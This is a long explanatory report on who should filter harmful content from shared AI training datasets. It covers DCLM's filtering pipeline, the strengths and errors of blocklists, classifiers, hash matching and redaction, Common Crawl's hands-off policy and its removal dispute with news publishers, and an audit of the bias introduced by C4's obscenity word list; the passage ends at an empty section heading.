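# Who should filter shared AI training datasets: removing harmful content from a common resource

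## How shared training datasets are built, filtered and passed on

The first and longest stage of building a large language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Most of that text comes from public web pages. Assembling such a corpus from scratch takes considerable money and skill, so many developers start from one of a few datasets that others have published for anyone to download. Image models depend on shared datasets in the same way.

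The maintainers of a shared dataset are the people or organisations that build, publish and update it. If they remove a page, no developer who later trains a model on the dataset will get that page from it. If they leave the page in, it reaches all of those models unless each developer finds and removes it. Filtering by the maintainers before anyone downloads the data is called upstream filtering, while filtering by each developer separately before training is called per-developer filtering. Between these two stages, someone may make a derivative dataset by selecting from, cleaning or relabelling an earlier one, and the result still reflects the choices made in building the earlier dataset.

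### From web crawl to trained model

DCLM (DataComp for Language Models) is a good example because its makers published almost every stage of the work. In 2024, a group of 59 researchers released it as a data selection contest in which everyone filters the same pool of text, trains a model by the same recipe, and compares test scores. The group's own entry, DCLM-Baseline, became a widely used training dataset.

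The process begins with Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that leaves most filtering to its users. Soldaini and colleagues drew on it for their own corpus, described in *Dolma* (2024), when it held over 250 billion pages collected since 2007. If the crawler never fetched a page, later dataset builders can add it only by crawling the site again.

The next step is to extract the text. A web page arrives as code, full of menus, footers and login buttons, and a program removes these to leave the readable text. For DCLM, this produced a pool of 240 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and on average is about three quarters of an English word. Vaishaal Shankar, who co-led the project, describes what happened to that pool in his lecture *Dataset Design for Large Language Models*.

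Simple rules removed roughly 80% of the documents. They dropped pages that were not in English, were on a list of adult or malicious sites, were too short or too long, or repeated themselves. A program then removed duplicates. It kept a compact record of every 13-token sequence it had processed and deleted any paragraph or document in which more than 80% of the sequences had already occurred. The last step used a classifier filter, a small model that scores each document so that the maintainer can discard those on the wrong side of a cut-off. The DCLM researchers trained theirs to distinguish 200,000 examples of good text from 200,000 random web pages. The good text came from a collection of AI-written answers to instructions and from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. They kept the top-scoring 10% of documents. This left about 3.8 trillion tokens in some 3 billion documents,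 or 1.4% of the original number of documents.

In principle, a developer with enough storage and computing power can still reverse these three removals by running the steps again with other settings, since the pool and the code are public. According to the dataset card, the documentation page for the DCLM Team's *DCLM-baseline*, each record includes the page's web address and its classifier score. A developer who has downloaded only DCLM-Baseline can therefore raise the cut-off or delete a particular site, but cannot lower the cut-off, because the dataset doesn't contain the rejected pages.

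*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a training mix of roughly 3.9 trillion tokens, of which 3.71 trillion came from DCLM-Baseline. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that four models of different sizes were trained on this mix, the largest for one and a half passes. Deleting a page from DCLM-Baseline now would not change those models. Only retraining would reliably remove the page's influence, and copies of the old versions would still circulate because the weights are public.

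Only a small part of this filtering, the list of adult and malicious sites, was aimed at harm. The rest served to raise test scores, and Shankar lists how to filter for safety without losing quality as an open question. The maintainers also cannot easily explain why a given page was removed. Shankar gives the example of a page selling vintage fishing lures, which passed all the rules but failed the classifier. "We don't know exactly why," his slide reads. If an author asked why DCLM had dropped her website, the maintainers could give her little more than a score. Sixteen of the researchers also sorted about 500 documents by hand. They agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and classifiers that matched their judgement more closely did not yield better training data.

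Other datasets have been derived from DCLM-Baseline. Hugging Face's *DCLM 100BT*, intended for cheap experiments, is a random sample of about 100 billion tokens, so it reproduces whatever the original filters let through. DCLM-Edu keeps the pages that a second classifier rates as educational. Corrections spread less easily than the data. In December 2024, later researchers reported that about 80% of DCLM-Baseline consisted of near-duplicates, which its makers had not known when they published it. The public listing in mlfoundations' *DCLM* collection gives the dataset's last update as July 2024, before that report.

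Some developers filter shared datasets again. *Apertus* (2025) describes how the developers of a Swiss open model took several shared English datasets, all overlapping subsets of Common Crawl, and applied their own checks. For the largest sites in the data, they fetched the current robots.txt files, in which website owners list what crawlers may not copy. They then deleted pages that owners had since closed to AI crawlers, even if the original crawl had been allowed years before. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. They also removed the 5% of web documents that looked most toxic in each of nine languages, but skipped that step for DCLM-Edu because it had already been through a selective educational filter. That may well be reasonable, but it assumes that a filter someone else built to find educational pages also excluded abusive ones.

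A developer can also start from crawled web pages. In *Olmo 3* (2025), 76.1% of the 6 trillion tokens in the successor model's training mix come from Common Crawl pages, which the developers processed with a pipeline they built themselves. Few groups have the means to do this.

### Four tools and two kinds of error

Every filter removes some harmless documents (false positives) and misses some harmful ones (false negatives). The common tools differ mainly in which of these mistakes they tend to make.

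The oldest tool is the blocklist, a list of web addresses or words that get a document removed or flagged. Address lists are fast, and were often compiled for another purpose. Penedo and colleagues, in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), whose rules DCLM copied, used a list of 4.6 million addresses originally meant for university networks. It matched 0.73% of the 832 million pages they tried it on. They checked the addresses with more than 4,000 matches by hand and found pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms among them. Fewer than a hundred sites were on the list by mistake, but these published so much that they made up a significant part of everything it blocked. Other maintainers knowingly accept such losses. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) used a list designed to miss as little as possible, and noted that it therefore contained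 many harmless sites.

Filters based on word lists can remove harmless documents because they ignore context. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found the word "bitch" throughout a collection of historical newspapers, where it always meant a female dog or other animal. For the multilingual corpus *mOSCAR* (2024), researchers removed documents containing words from a toxic-word list, then read 1,000 randomly chosen removals in each of English and French. They found toxic content in 568 documents, though their wording leaves unclear whether that is per 1,000 or out of all 2,000. On either reading, more than four in ten of the removals they read were false positives.

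A classifier filter can take account of more than single words, though not always well. One that Arnett and colleagues tested on old texts gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters, and reacted to words such as "fear" and "army". What a classifier adds is a dial. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier gives each a score between 0 and 1. The maintainer removes everything above a threshold. With invented but plausible numbers, the choice might look like this:

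| Threshold | Harmful documents removed | Harmful documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 2 | 1,500 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 removes 13 more harmful documents but also 1,300 more harmless ones. In a corpus of 3 billion documents, about the size of DCLM-Baseline, filtering at the lowest threshold with the same rates would delete 450 million harmless documents and still leave 600,000 harmful ones.

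In practice, the threshold often depends on how much text a maintainer needs. *Dolma* trained one classifier for hate and another for sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" text, and tried two thresholds. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the content, while 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. The stricter setting generally gave better test results, but *Dolma* used the lenient one because the stricter one would have left the dataset short of its target size. The 5% rule in *Apertus* instead fixes the share removed, which is the same for every language regardless of how much abuse that language's pages contain.

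Hash matching detects known files. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and identical files have identical hashes. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known illegal images, and a maintainer can compare a dataset against such a list without looking at the pictures. Some kinds of hash still match after a picture has changed size or format. False positives are rare, but the method misses illegal images that no one has yet reported, because they are not on any list.

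The fourth tool, redaction, removes a detail and keeps the document. The Dolma researchers used fixed text patterns to search for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet), because more careful detection software was too slow for a corpus of that size. They replaced each detail with a marker in web documents that contained five or fewer, and deleted web documents that contained more. The markers affected 0.02% of documents and the deletions 0.001%, and neither changed the model's performance. Fixed patterns can find email addresses because these follow a standard format, but they miss details that don't, such as a sentence about a named person's illness.

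False negatives are also harder to count than false positives. A maintainer can estimate false positives by reading a sample of what the filter removed, as the mOSCAR researchers did. To estimate false negatives, the maintainer has to search through everything that remains, where harmful documents may be very rare.

### Four kinds of content

Maintainers use these tools on material that has little in common except that someone wants it gone.

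Dataset builders have the least choice about illegal material. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to possess in most countries, so they do not weigh its usefulness against its harm. Filtering it is difficult in practice because researchers generally cannot gather examples to train a classifier, which makes hash lists especially important. Once a dataset is released, everyone who downloaded it may have the same illegal files.

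Whether personal data should be removed depends largely on whose it is and where it appeared. A plumber's phone number is the same string on his own website and in a leaked medical record. The person concerned can often tell such cases apart better than any filter can, and in many countries has a legal right to object. Shared datasets therefore need a way to receive requests from these people as well as redaction. The DCLM-Baseline card's section on personal and sensitive information contains only a placeholder asking for more information.

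Toxic text includes abuse, slurs and threats, but the Dolma researchers wrote that toxicity has no single definition. It varies with the task and with the curators' social identities, and the beliefs of the people who label examples influence what a detector learns. They added that existing detection methods discriminate against minority groups. Arnett and colleagues cite evidence that blocking pornographic sites also reduces the amount of text by or about LGBTQ+ people and of text in African American English. They assign the lowest of their four toxicity grades to text that reports a stereotype without promoting it. A history of lynching may share most of its vocabulary with a call for one, yet a reasonable person might want a model to learn from the history. Deletion is therefore only one option, and some maintainers label or rewrite toxic passages instead.

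Dual-use knowledge has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. A paper identifying mutations that let a virus spread more easily can help people design vaccines, and possibly help someone plan an attack. Such a paper is polite, legal and often of high quality, so a toxicity filter would not flag it and a quality filter would probably rate it highly. The worry is what a model could do after learning from many such papers together. Few dataset maintainers have the subject expertise to judge that, and when a paper is removed by mistake, the model does not learn the science in it.

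### Datasets as a commons

The theory of the commons deals with the old problem of a resource that many people use and nobody in particular looks after. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) traces the theory from pastures to training data.

In 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that a shared resource is doomed to overuse. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner 10 but eats grass that costs the group 30, or 3 per herder. The owner gains 7 even though the group as a whole loses 20. Every herder has the same incentive, so they all add cows until the pasture fails. Hardin's readers concluded that only private ownership or outside coercion could prevent this.

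Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, replied in 1990 that Hardin had described something else. His pasture was a case of open access, a resource that anyone may use and no rules govern. Many real commons have a definite community of users who make and enforce their own rules, and she documented irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and alpine pastures, some of which people had run in this way for centuries. From the ones that lasted she drew eight design principles:

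1. It is clear what the resource is and who may use it.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and what people take bears some relation to what they contribute.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Those who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them.
5. Penalties for breaking the rules start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence.
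6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to organise.
8. In larger systems, smaller units of governance sit within bigger ones.

Unlike a pasture, a dataset such as DCLM-Baseline isn't used up when developers copy it. Charlotte Hess and Ostrom argued in 2007 that knowledge can still be a commons, because storing it, passing it on and maintaining its quality use limited resources. For a dataset, Garrido-Merchán identifies the scarce resource as the work of hosting, documenting and curating it, tracking where its contents came from, and defending its licence.

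Hardin's calculation is then reversed, because one developer bears the cost and all of them share the benefit. Suppose ten developers use a dataset, and checking it properly would cost one of them 30 but be worth 10 to each. The group would gain 70, but the developer who did the checking would lose 20, so each has a reason to wait for someone else. The danger is that too little checking gets done, not that the dataset is overused.

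Filtering takes fairly little computing time. The Dolma researchers estimated that one large rented server could run their filtering software over 200 terabytes of raw files in five days. People's time for checking the results is much scarcer. Penedo and colleagues inspected only the blocked addresses with the most matches, and the mOSCAR researchers checked removals only in the two languages they spoke natively. Arnett and colleagues labelled 15 passages by hand to test their instructions, then had a language model label two million.

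## Common Crawl: an archive that leaves most filtering to its users

Most of the datasets described so far start from Common Crawl, which a small California nonprofit has been building since 2008 and gives away. The nonprofit deliberately removes very little of what others consider harmful, because its staff think the archive's users should decide what to leave out.

Common Crawl publishes its archive as separate crawls, about one a month. According to its *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the latest ran from 6 to 19 November and collected 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains. About 768 million of the page addresses were new to the archive. The organisation's homepage, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, lists over 300 billion pages in total, with 3 to 5 billion new ones added each month. That rate fits earlier years better than 2026, when each monthly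 crawl has held around 2 billion pages, many of them fetched before.

*Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, gives a detailed outside account of how Common Crawl works. Baack interviewed the director and the main crawl engineer for about 40 minutes each, and read the organisation's website, mailing list and earlier interviews with its leaders. Common Crawl had three employees at the time, so two interviews are stronger evidence than they would normally be, though the director had held the post for only a few months.

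### How the crawler chooses pages

The crawler works from a database of known addresses, which held about 25 billion in August 2023, and fetches only a fraction of them each month. To choose, it ranks web domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily someone could reach a domain by following links from other domains. The score of a domain *x* is

H(*x*) = Σ 1 / d(*y*, *x*)

where the sum runs over every other domain *y*, and d(*y*, *x*) is the number of links on the shortest path from *y* to *x*. Domains with no path to *x* add nothing.

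Suppose two personal blogs link to a village history site, and nobody links to the blogs. The history site scores 2. Only one domain links to a recipe site, but it is a newspaper that 1,000 other domains link to. Each of those domains is two steps away from the recipe site and adds a half, so the recipe site scores 501.

A domain with a high harmonic centrality score is more likely to enter the crawl, and the crawler can take more of its pages. Staff preferred this measure to others, including the kind used in Google's PageRank, because they thought it was better at avoiding spam. The crawler also favours pages that it has never fetched or has not fetched for some time. Even so, the engineer told Baack that about half of each crawl consisted of addresses fetched before, and in November 2026 the share was about 65%.

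The archive is a lopsided sample of the web. The engineer called the common claim that Common Crawl contains the entire web "absolutely not true". Common Crawl never copies a whole site. Its computers are in the United States, so a site with several languages may send them the English version. If the only link to a page is on Facebook, which blocks the crawler, the page will not enter the archive.

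The director also defended the size limit by saying that a crawl ten times larger would bring in more "junk" for users to filter out. So Common Crawl does make choices for its users, but it does so by counting links, without judging what a page says.

### How much AI training has rested on it

Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl. The number may be higher, since some developers disclosed too little to tell. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens in the training data for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that the original ChatGPT descended from.

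The New York Times gave a figure of 60% when it sued OpenAI at the end of 2023, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. The two figures measure different things. OpenAI drew on its smaller, more selective sources more often during training, so Common Crawl made up a smaller share of the text used in training than of the text collected.

The archive is also used to build datasets for image models. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that the builders of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, started from Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022.

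Once many models had used the archive, leaving it out became harder to justify. BigScience, an international project that built an open language model in 2021 and 2022, added a filtered version to its training data partly because omitting it would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models. Developers who could crawl the web themselves may still have reasons to use Common Crawl, but Baack found no alternative for smaller groups that could neither crawl billions of pages nor pay for a commercial database.

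### The case for removing little

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl to give researchers and small companies the kind of web data that only a large search engine had. Its use as a source of AI training data came later. Elbaz had joined Google in 2003, when it bought his advertising company, and left in 2007. He worried that Google's vast store of data would make it "a monopoly of innovation".

Different users of such an archive want incompatible things. The director gave the example of a researcher measuring how common hate speech is in a particular country, who would get the wrong answer if Common Crawl had already deleted it. The organisation made the same argument about spam in a 2011 blog post, since anyone building a spam filter needs examples of spam. AI developers can delete hate speech from their own copies of the data, but the researcher has no way to restore pages that the archive left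 out.

When Baack asked about AI, the director objected to "ripping pages out of the internet" to change what a language model does. The director thought that developers should make such changes "at the point of use" and that a machine should be able to read any web page a person may read.

Staff do make an exception for spam, despite the 2011 argument. Some spammers build networks of pages that link mostly to one another, and a crawler that enters one may get stuck there. The director described crawls in which 80% of the pages might come from one such network "trying to sell you blenders and stuff". At the time of the interviews, staff monitored the crawl by hand and intervened only for spam. They removed material because it interfered with making an archive, rather than because it could hurt someone.

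Labels can help users filter without deleting anything from the archive. In 2025, Common Crawl began publishing labels from GneissWeb, an IBM project, which rate pages for quality and sort them into categories such as medicine and education. A developer can use the labels to select pages, while a hate-speech researcher can ignore them. The labels would not identify abusive pages, so the developer would still have to find those.

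### What Baack thinks is wrong with it

Baack accepts much of this. He credits Common Crawl with helping small groups build models, and points out that outsiders can inspect a dataset made from a public archive more easily than a company's private one. He mainly criticizes what happened after Common Crawl left the filtering to others.

Most of the developers in Baack's sample used a version of the archive that someone else had filtered. This weakens the case for leaving filtering to developers, which depends on each one doing it carefully for its own purpose. The two most popular versions were C4, which Google researchers filtered partly with a word list, and Pile-CC, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI kept pages that resembled those Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and decided how close the resemblance had to be based on how much text it needed. Reddit's users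 are mostly white and male, and the site had struggled for years with abusive communities, so their approval was an odd standard for choosing training data that other developers would use.

The teams that made the popular filtered versions were building their own models, and according to Baack none of them later updated their filters to address criticism or suit other uses. Common Crawl meant to leave filtering decisions to thousands of users, but in practice a handful of research teams made them.

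This is a serious objection, but it doesn't show that Common Crawl should delete hate speech. Researchers who study hate speech would still lose their data, and a poor filter at the source would do more damage than a poor filter in C4, because nobody could go back to an unfiltered archive. Baack's evidence stops in October 2023, and some later developers have done more. The Swiss team behind Apertus, for example, filtered shared datasets again before training on them.

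Baack thought Common Crawl unlikely to become more selective, so several of his recommendations would leave the contents of the archive unchanged. One was to change the terms of use to require attribution from anyone who trains a language model on the data. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed nothing about the training data of GPT-4 and Llama 2. With attribution, someone who found a fault in a particular crawl could work out which models it might have affected. Common Crawl would have trouble enforcing the rule against developers who didn't disclose their use of the data, but those developers would be violating the terms. Baack suggested that the terms could also require developers to document how they prevent harmful output and the copying of protected works.

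He wanted the organisation to explain its decisions and finances, and to create a formal way for people to make requests about the crawl. Communities could suggest pages that a link-counting crawler would miss, and Common Crawl could publish measurements of how much toxic text its crawls contain. He proposed that separate organisations do the filtering, maintaining and improving filtered versions in public. They would be responsible for the work, but someone would have to fund it.

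Common Crawl has since taken up part of this. In its *Q2 2026 Update*, executive director Skrenta describes efforts to cover languages that are often underrepresented in large web datasets. The organisation also invites native speakers to check the links that volunteers suggest for its crawl. These changes add pages but do not establish who can have a page removed.

### What happens to a removal request

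A website owner who wants to leave has to deal separately with future crawls and with those already published.

A site owner can block future crawls fairly simply by adding two lines to the site's robots.txt file, one naming Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, and the other telling it to stay away from the whole site. Common Crawl's *CCBot* page gives the wording, warns that other crawlers pretend to be CCBot, and explains how to check a visitor's network address to see whether it is genuine. This relies on the crawler's cooperation, but Common Crawl says it obeys robots.txt, and large sites such as Facebook have used the file to block it.

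Owners can also send a legal request. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing an opt-out registry of all the requests it had received, explaining that many users of its data did not know about them. Users still have to consult the registry and remove the listed sites from any older crawls they use. The News/Media Alliance, a trade association of publishers, complained in its *Letter to Common Crawl 4.29.2026* (2026) that the registry was one of 27 links at the bottom of the homepage and contained no instruction against using the listed sites' content.

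Pages are much harder to remove from crawls that have already been published. Common Crawl stores them in large files in the WARC format, which libraries and other web archives also use. The November 2026 crawl has 100,000 of these files, each with about 22,000 pages, and an index records where each page is. Skrenta (2025) wrote in *Setting the Record Straight* that Common Crawl cannot edit the files after publication without breaking their integrity. When it receives a removal request, it leaves the addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public search tools and indexes.

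Hiding a page from the index stops people from looking it up, but offers little protection against AI training, because developers can download the archive's files in bulk and read the page without using the index. A publisher who searches the index and finds nothing may reasonably conclude that the page is gone.

Common Crawl could remove pages from past crawls by writing new copies of the WARC files without those pages and rebuilding the index to match. Doing this across many years of crawls would be expensive for a small organisation, and researchers who wanted to repeat an earlier study would no longer have quite the same data. Those are good reasons for reluctance, but they don't make removal impossible, and Common Crawl reserves the right in its terms of use to remove any content at any time.

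Common Crawl may be able to do more when pressed. Piracy Monitor, in *Netherlands*, reported that Common Crawl had removed 2 million news articles at the request of BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy organisation. If it took them out of the files, then it can edit the archive. If it took them only out of the index, bulk users still have them. Either way, Common Crawl cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded or the datasets they have made from them.

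### The publishers' dispute, 2023 to 2026

By 2023, publishers were asking Common Crawl to remove their content. The News/Media Alliance wrote in April 2026 that some of its members had sent requests more than two and a half years earlier, without result. The New York Times also pressed Common Crawl to remove its articles, and the Danish Rights Alliance requested removals for Danish publishers. According to Tobitt, Common Crawl agreed to remove the Times's content and confirmed the Danish request.

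On 4 November 2025, The Atlantic reported that articles from both were still in the archive, and said that Common Crawl appeared to be lying to publishers. The dispute was partly about the public search tool, which could show "no captures" for pages that were still in the files. Skrenta told the magazine that publishers who didn't want their content on the internet shouldn't have put it there.

Skrenta published a reply the same day, denying that Common Crawl had lied. He wrote that it answered requests promptly and had never claimed that removal was immediate or complete. He said a "no captures" result reflects how the organisation generates its indexes and does not confirm that a page is gone.

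This explanation largely confirms the factual point. If Common Crawl does not edit published files, a newspaper's old articles stay in those files even after Common Crawl agrees to remove them. Skrenta evidently used "removal" for a process that leaves the files unchanged, but a newspaper's lawyer would probably take the word to mean deletion. Whether anyone was dishonest depends on what Common Crawl told each publisher at the time.

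Skrenta also denied that the crawler goes behind paywalls, saying that it never logs in to a site. That may be true even if the archive contains subscriber-only articles. Some news sites send the full text to every visitor and use a script to hide it, so a crawler that doesn't run the script receives the whole article.

Lawyers and trade associations then took up the argument. In its letter of 29 April 2026, the News/Media Alliance asked Common Crawl to delete publishers' content on request, forbid the use of its archive for AI, and warn users that they must respect the registry. The Alliance attached a long list of sites to add, from CNN to small-town newspapers.

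The Alliance also objected to a clause in the terms of use that makes users cover Common Crawl's losses if their use of the data leads to a legal claim. The clause explicitly includes AI training and copyright infringement, and the Alliance read it as a tacit admission that such use is unlawful. That inference seems weak, because organisations often ask for protection against claims they expect to defeat. The clause does, however, leave users with the legal risk as well as the filtering.

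Digital Content Next is a US association whose members include the Associated Press, the New York Times and Bloomberg, according to Search Engine Land. In June 2026, its lawyers sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop collecting and sharing members' protected content and remove what it already had. According to Tobitt, who saw the letter, the lawyers also wrote that Common Crawl had in some cases told publishers it was complying, then said after long delays that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so. They were considering whether this amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation.

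The lawyers also argued that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". If Common Crawl needs permission to copy an article, a registry of objections wrongly puts the burden on copyright holders, however well it works. Common Crawl has tried to stay within fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission, partly by sampling sites instead of copying them whole.

Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. He said on Common Crawl's online forum that the organisation was helping to develop standard ways for website owners to state whether AI developers may use their content. Such standards could make objections easier for owners to express and for machines to read, but they would not change the older files.

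No publisher appears to have sued Common Crawl itself since then. Copyright owners have instead sued developers who used its data. On 21 October 2026, the music publisher Reservoir sued Anthropic over the lyrics to 853 songs, alleging that the company had trained its Claude models on lyrics obtained through Common Crawl and two other collections (PayAuthors, *Independent publisher Reservoir sues Anthropic over lyrics to 853 songs*, 2026). A developer has more money than a small nonprofit and sells a product. But even a successful claim against one developer would leave the archive available to the others.

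### From one founder to AI companies

For more than 15 years, Elbaz provided nearly all of Common Crawl's money, and for much of that time it had one employee. In 2023 it hired more staff and began looking for donations. OpenAI and Anthropic have since donated, which has led critics to ask whether an archive that AI companies help fund can deal fairly with people who want their work kept out of AI.

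Skrenta wrote in 2025 that these donations were "a small fraction of our overall operating needs" and that no donor controls what the organisation collects or removes. However, the News/Media Alliance calculated from Common Crawl's tax filings that over 60% of donated funds in 2024 came from donors with direct or close ties to leading AI companies or data brokers. It also found that more than half of that money came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Schmidt Foundation. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $100,000.

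The two accounts are hard to reconcile because, by the Alliance's figures, those three donors alone gave more than 30% of the year's donations. Skrenta's statement could still hold if the organisation spent much more than it raised that year, or if most of the 30% came from the Schmidt Foundation, which is not an AI company. The Alliance is also a party to the dispute and decided which donors counted as closely affiliated. Still, "a small fraction" gives readers little idea of how much the AI industry contributed in 2024.

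There is less reason to think the donations led to the policy. Common Crawl was already defending the inclusion of spam in 2011, when its founder was funding it and large language models did not exist, so the donors are supporting an approach that already suited them.

But a conflict of interest can exist without anyone giving instructions. Deleting old articles would cost Common Crawl money and make the archive less useful to some of its donors, while the benefit would go mainly to publishers. Common Crawl has also promoted its role in AI and encouraged website owners to stay in. Its homepage first mentioned language models in August 2023, when a new version briefly advertised that the archive had provided 82% of the raw tokens for GPT-3. In 2025 Common Crawl published a blog post headed "Why Your Content Needs to Exist in AI Training Data", and in 2026 it released a guide for website owners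 who want to stay visible to AI systems.

AI companies can reasonably contribute to Common Crawl's upkeep, since they use it heavily. The problem is that they can withdraw their donations, and the organisation that depends on this money also decides how much to spend on removals.

### Personal data, illegal images and hazardous text

The dispute has mostly been about copyright, and the remedies suit people who own websites. Someone whose home address appears on another person's site cannot edit that site's robots.txt file. The registry was set up for content owners, and she may not be one. There may be nobody who wants to object to the inclusion of dual-use knowledge, because a journal that publishes a paper on how viruses spread generally wants people to read it.

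Common Crawl's argument about hate speech applies equally to such a paper, which many scientists would want in an archive. The organisation has supported safety work that helps users do their own checking. In February 2025, it took part in the launch of ROOST, a project to make online-safety tools available to smaller organisations and independent developers.

The argument does not extend to CSAM, which users generally cannot lawfully keep. The main crawl reduces one part of the risk because it mostly stores the code of web pages and seldom the pictures on them. But that code contains the addresses of the pictures, which people who build image datasets collect and use to download the images from the original sites. An illegal picture can therefore end up in a dataset even though the archive never held a copy.

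## C4: a word list whose mistakes were inherited

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is one of the two filtered versions of Common Crawl that Baack found most popular. Google researchers built it in 2019 to train the language model T5. One cleaning rule deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of obscenities. Developers who later trained on C4 did so without those pages, whether or not they would have chosen to remove them.

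### The cleaning rules

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) describe the rules in about half a page of *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. They started with the text of Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl, much of which was menus, error messages and other unwanted text. They kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. They dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences or contained a curly bracket, which is common in code and rare in prose. They also dropped pages unless a language detector gave at least a 99% probability that the text was English. After removing repeated passages, they had about 750 gigabytes of text.

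The obscenities came from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", which its compilers made to keep a search engine from suggesting those words as people typed. A mistake there matters little, because a user who wants the word can type it in full. In C4, the filter deleted any page that contained a listed word. The researchers were filtering more for usefulness than for harm, and they mentioned offensive language alongside placeholder text and source code as content unlikely to help with the tasks they cared about.

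A rule that deletes a page for one match is hardest on long pages. Suppose that one word in 10,000 of ordinary, harmless prose happens to be on the list. A page of *n* words then survives with probability

(1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

which is 96% for a page of 400 words, 37% for an article of 10,000 words, and less than 1% for a book of 50,000. The rate is invented, but the pattern holds for any rate above zero.

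### What the list removed

Google published the scripts for making C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars, so few people could check the result. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, put three versions online for anyone to download. One contained all the English pages in the crawl, another had been filtered by every rule except the word list, and the last was C4 itself, so comparing the last two shows what the word list removed.

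The word-list filter removed 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. Part of that gap is probably because a single listed word was enough to delete a document, and longer documents are more likely to contain one. Explicit stories may also be longer than other documents.

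The auditors took a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages and used a program to sort them into 50 groups by their distinctive words. Sixteen groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the other groups contained hate speech, but others were about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. The auditors did not report a total for offensive pages, and the 31% cannot serve as one because it leaves out hate speech and may include sexual pages that are not offensive.

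The auditors also tested whether pages that mention particular groups of people were more likely to disappear. For each of 22 identity terms they computed the pointwise mutual information between the term and removal:

PMI = log [ P(term and removed) / (P(term) × P(removed)) ]

This is zero if the list removes pages with the term as often as other pages, and positive if it removes them more often. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", scored highest, above words for race and ethnicity. The auditors read a sample of 50 removed pages by hand. Of those mentioning "lesbian", 22% were not offensive or not sexual, as were 36% of those mentioning "gay". Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample was small, and most of the pages in it were the kind the list was meant to remove.

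The differences between dialects were much larger. The auditors guessed each page's dialect using a program trained on 60 million tweets, which had been matched by location to US census data. The word list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A program trained on tweets may misjudge web pages, and it identifies a way of writing rather than the writer's race. Even so, its errors would have to be very uneven across dialects to produce a gap of 42% to 6%.

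Most of C4's shortage of African American English predates the word list. Only about 255,000 of its documents, or 0.07%, are in that dialect. The list removed 42% of such documents, and without it there would be about 440,000, or 0.11% of the larger dataset. The earlier shortage may come from the crawl itself, or from the punctuation and language rules, which favour standard edited English.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested the same list and six other filters on newer pages. They took five samples of about 103,000 pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl, found the names of people in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database built from Wikidata. Then they counted how many mentions each filter would remove if it deleted the sentences it flagged. C4's list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of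 Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries or from minorities such as African Americans, the figures were 3% for women and 1.6% for men. Since C4 deletes whole pages, it would remove more mentions than this in practice.

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters systematically make women less visible. Their figures support this for C4's list, but hardly at all for Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Perspective removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of mentions in every group. The most commonly removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, so part of the gap reflects pornography. "Dick" was one of the five words from C4's list that matched most often, and because every sentence in the test names a person, some of these matches were presumably men called Dick. A second word list, compiled from hate speech, often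 matched the phrase "married to".

The list also misses hostility that uses none of its words. Dodge and colleagues asked a model descended from T5 roughly 294,000 questions that made it choose between two ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to link "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". The researchers did not show that this difference caused the model's bias, but the word list had not removed it from C4.

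### How the list spread

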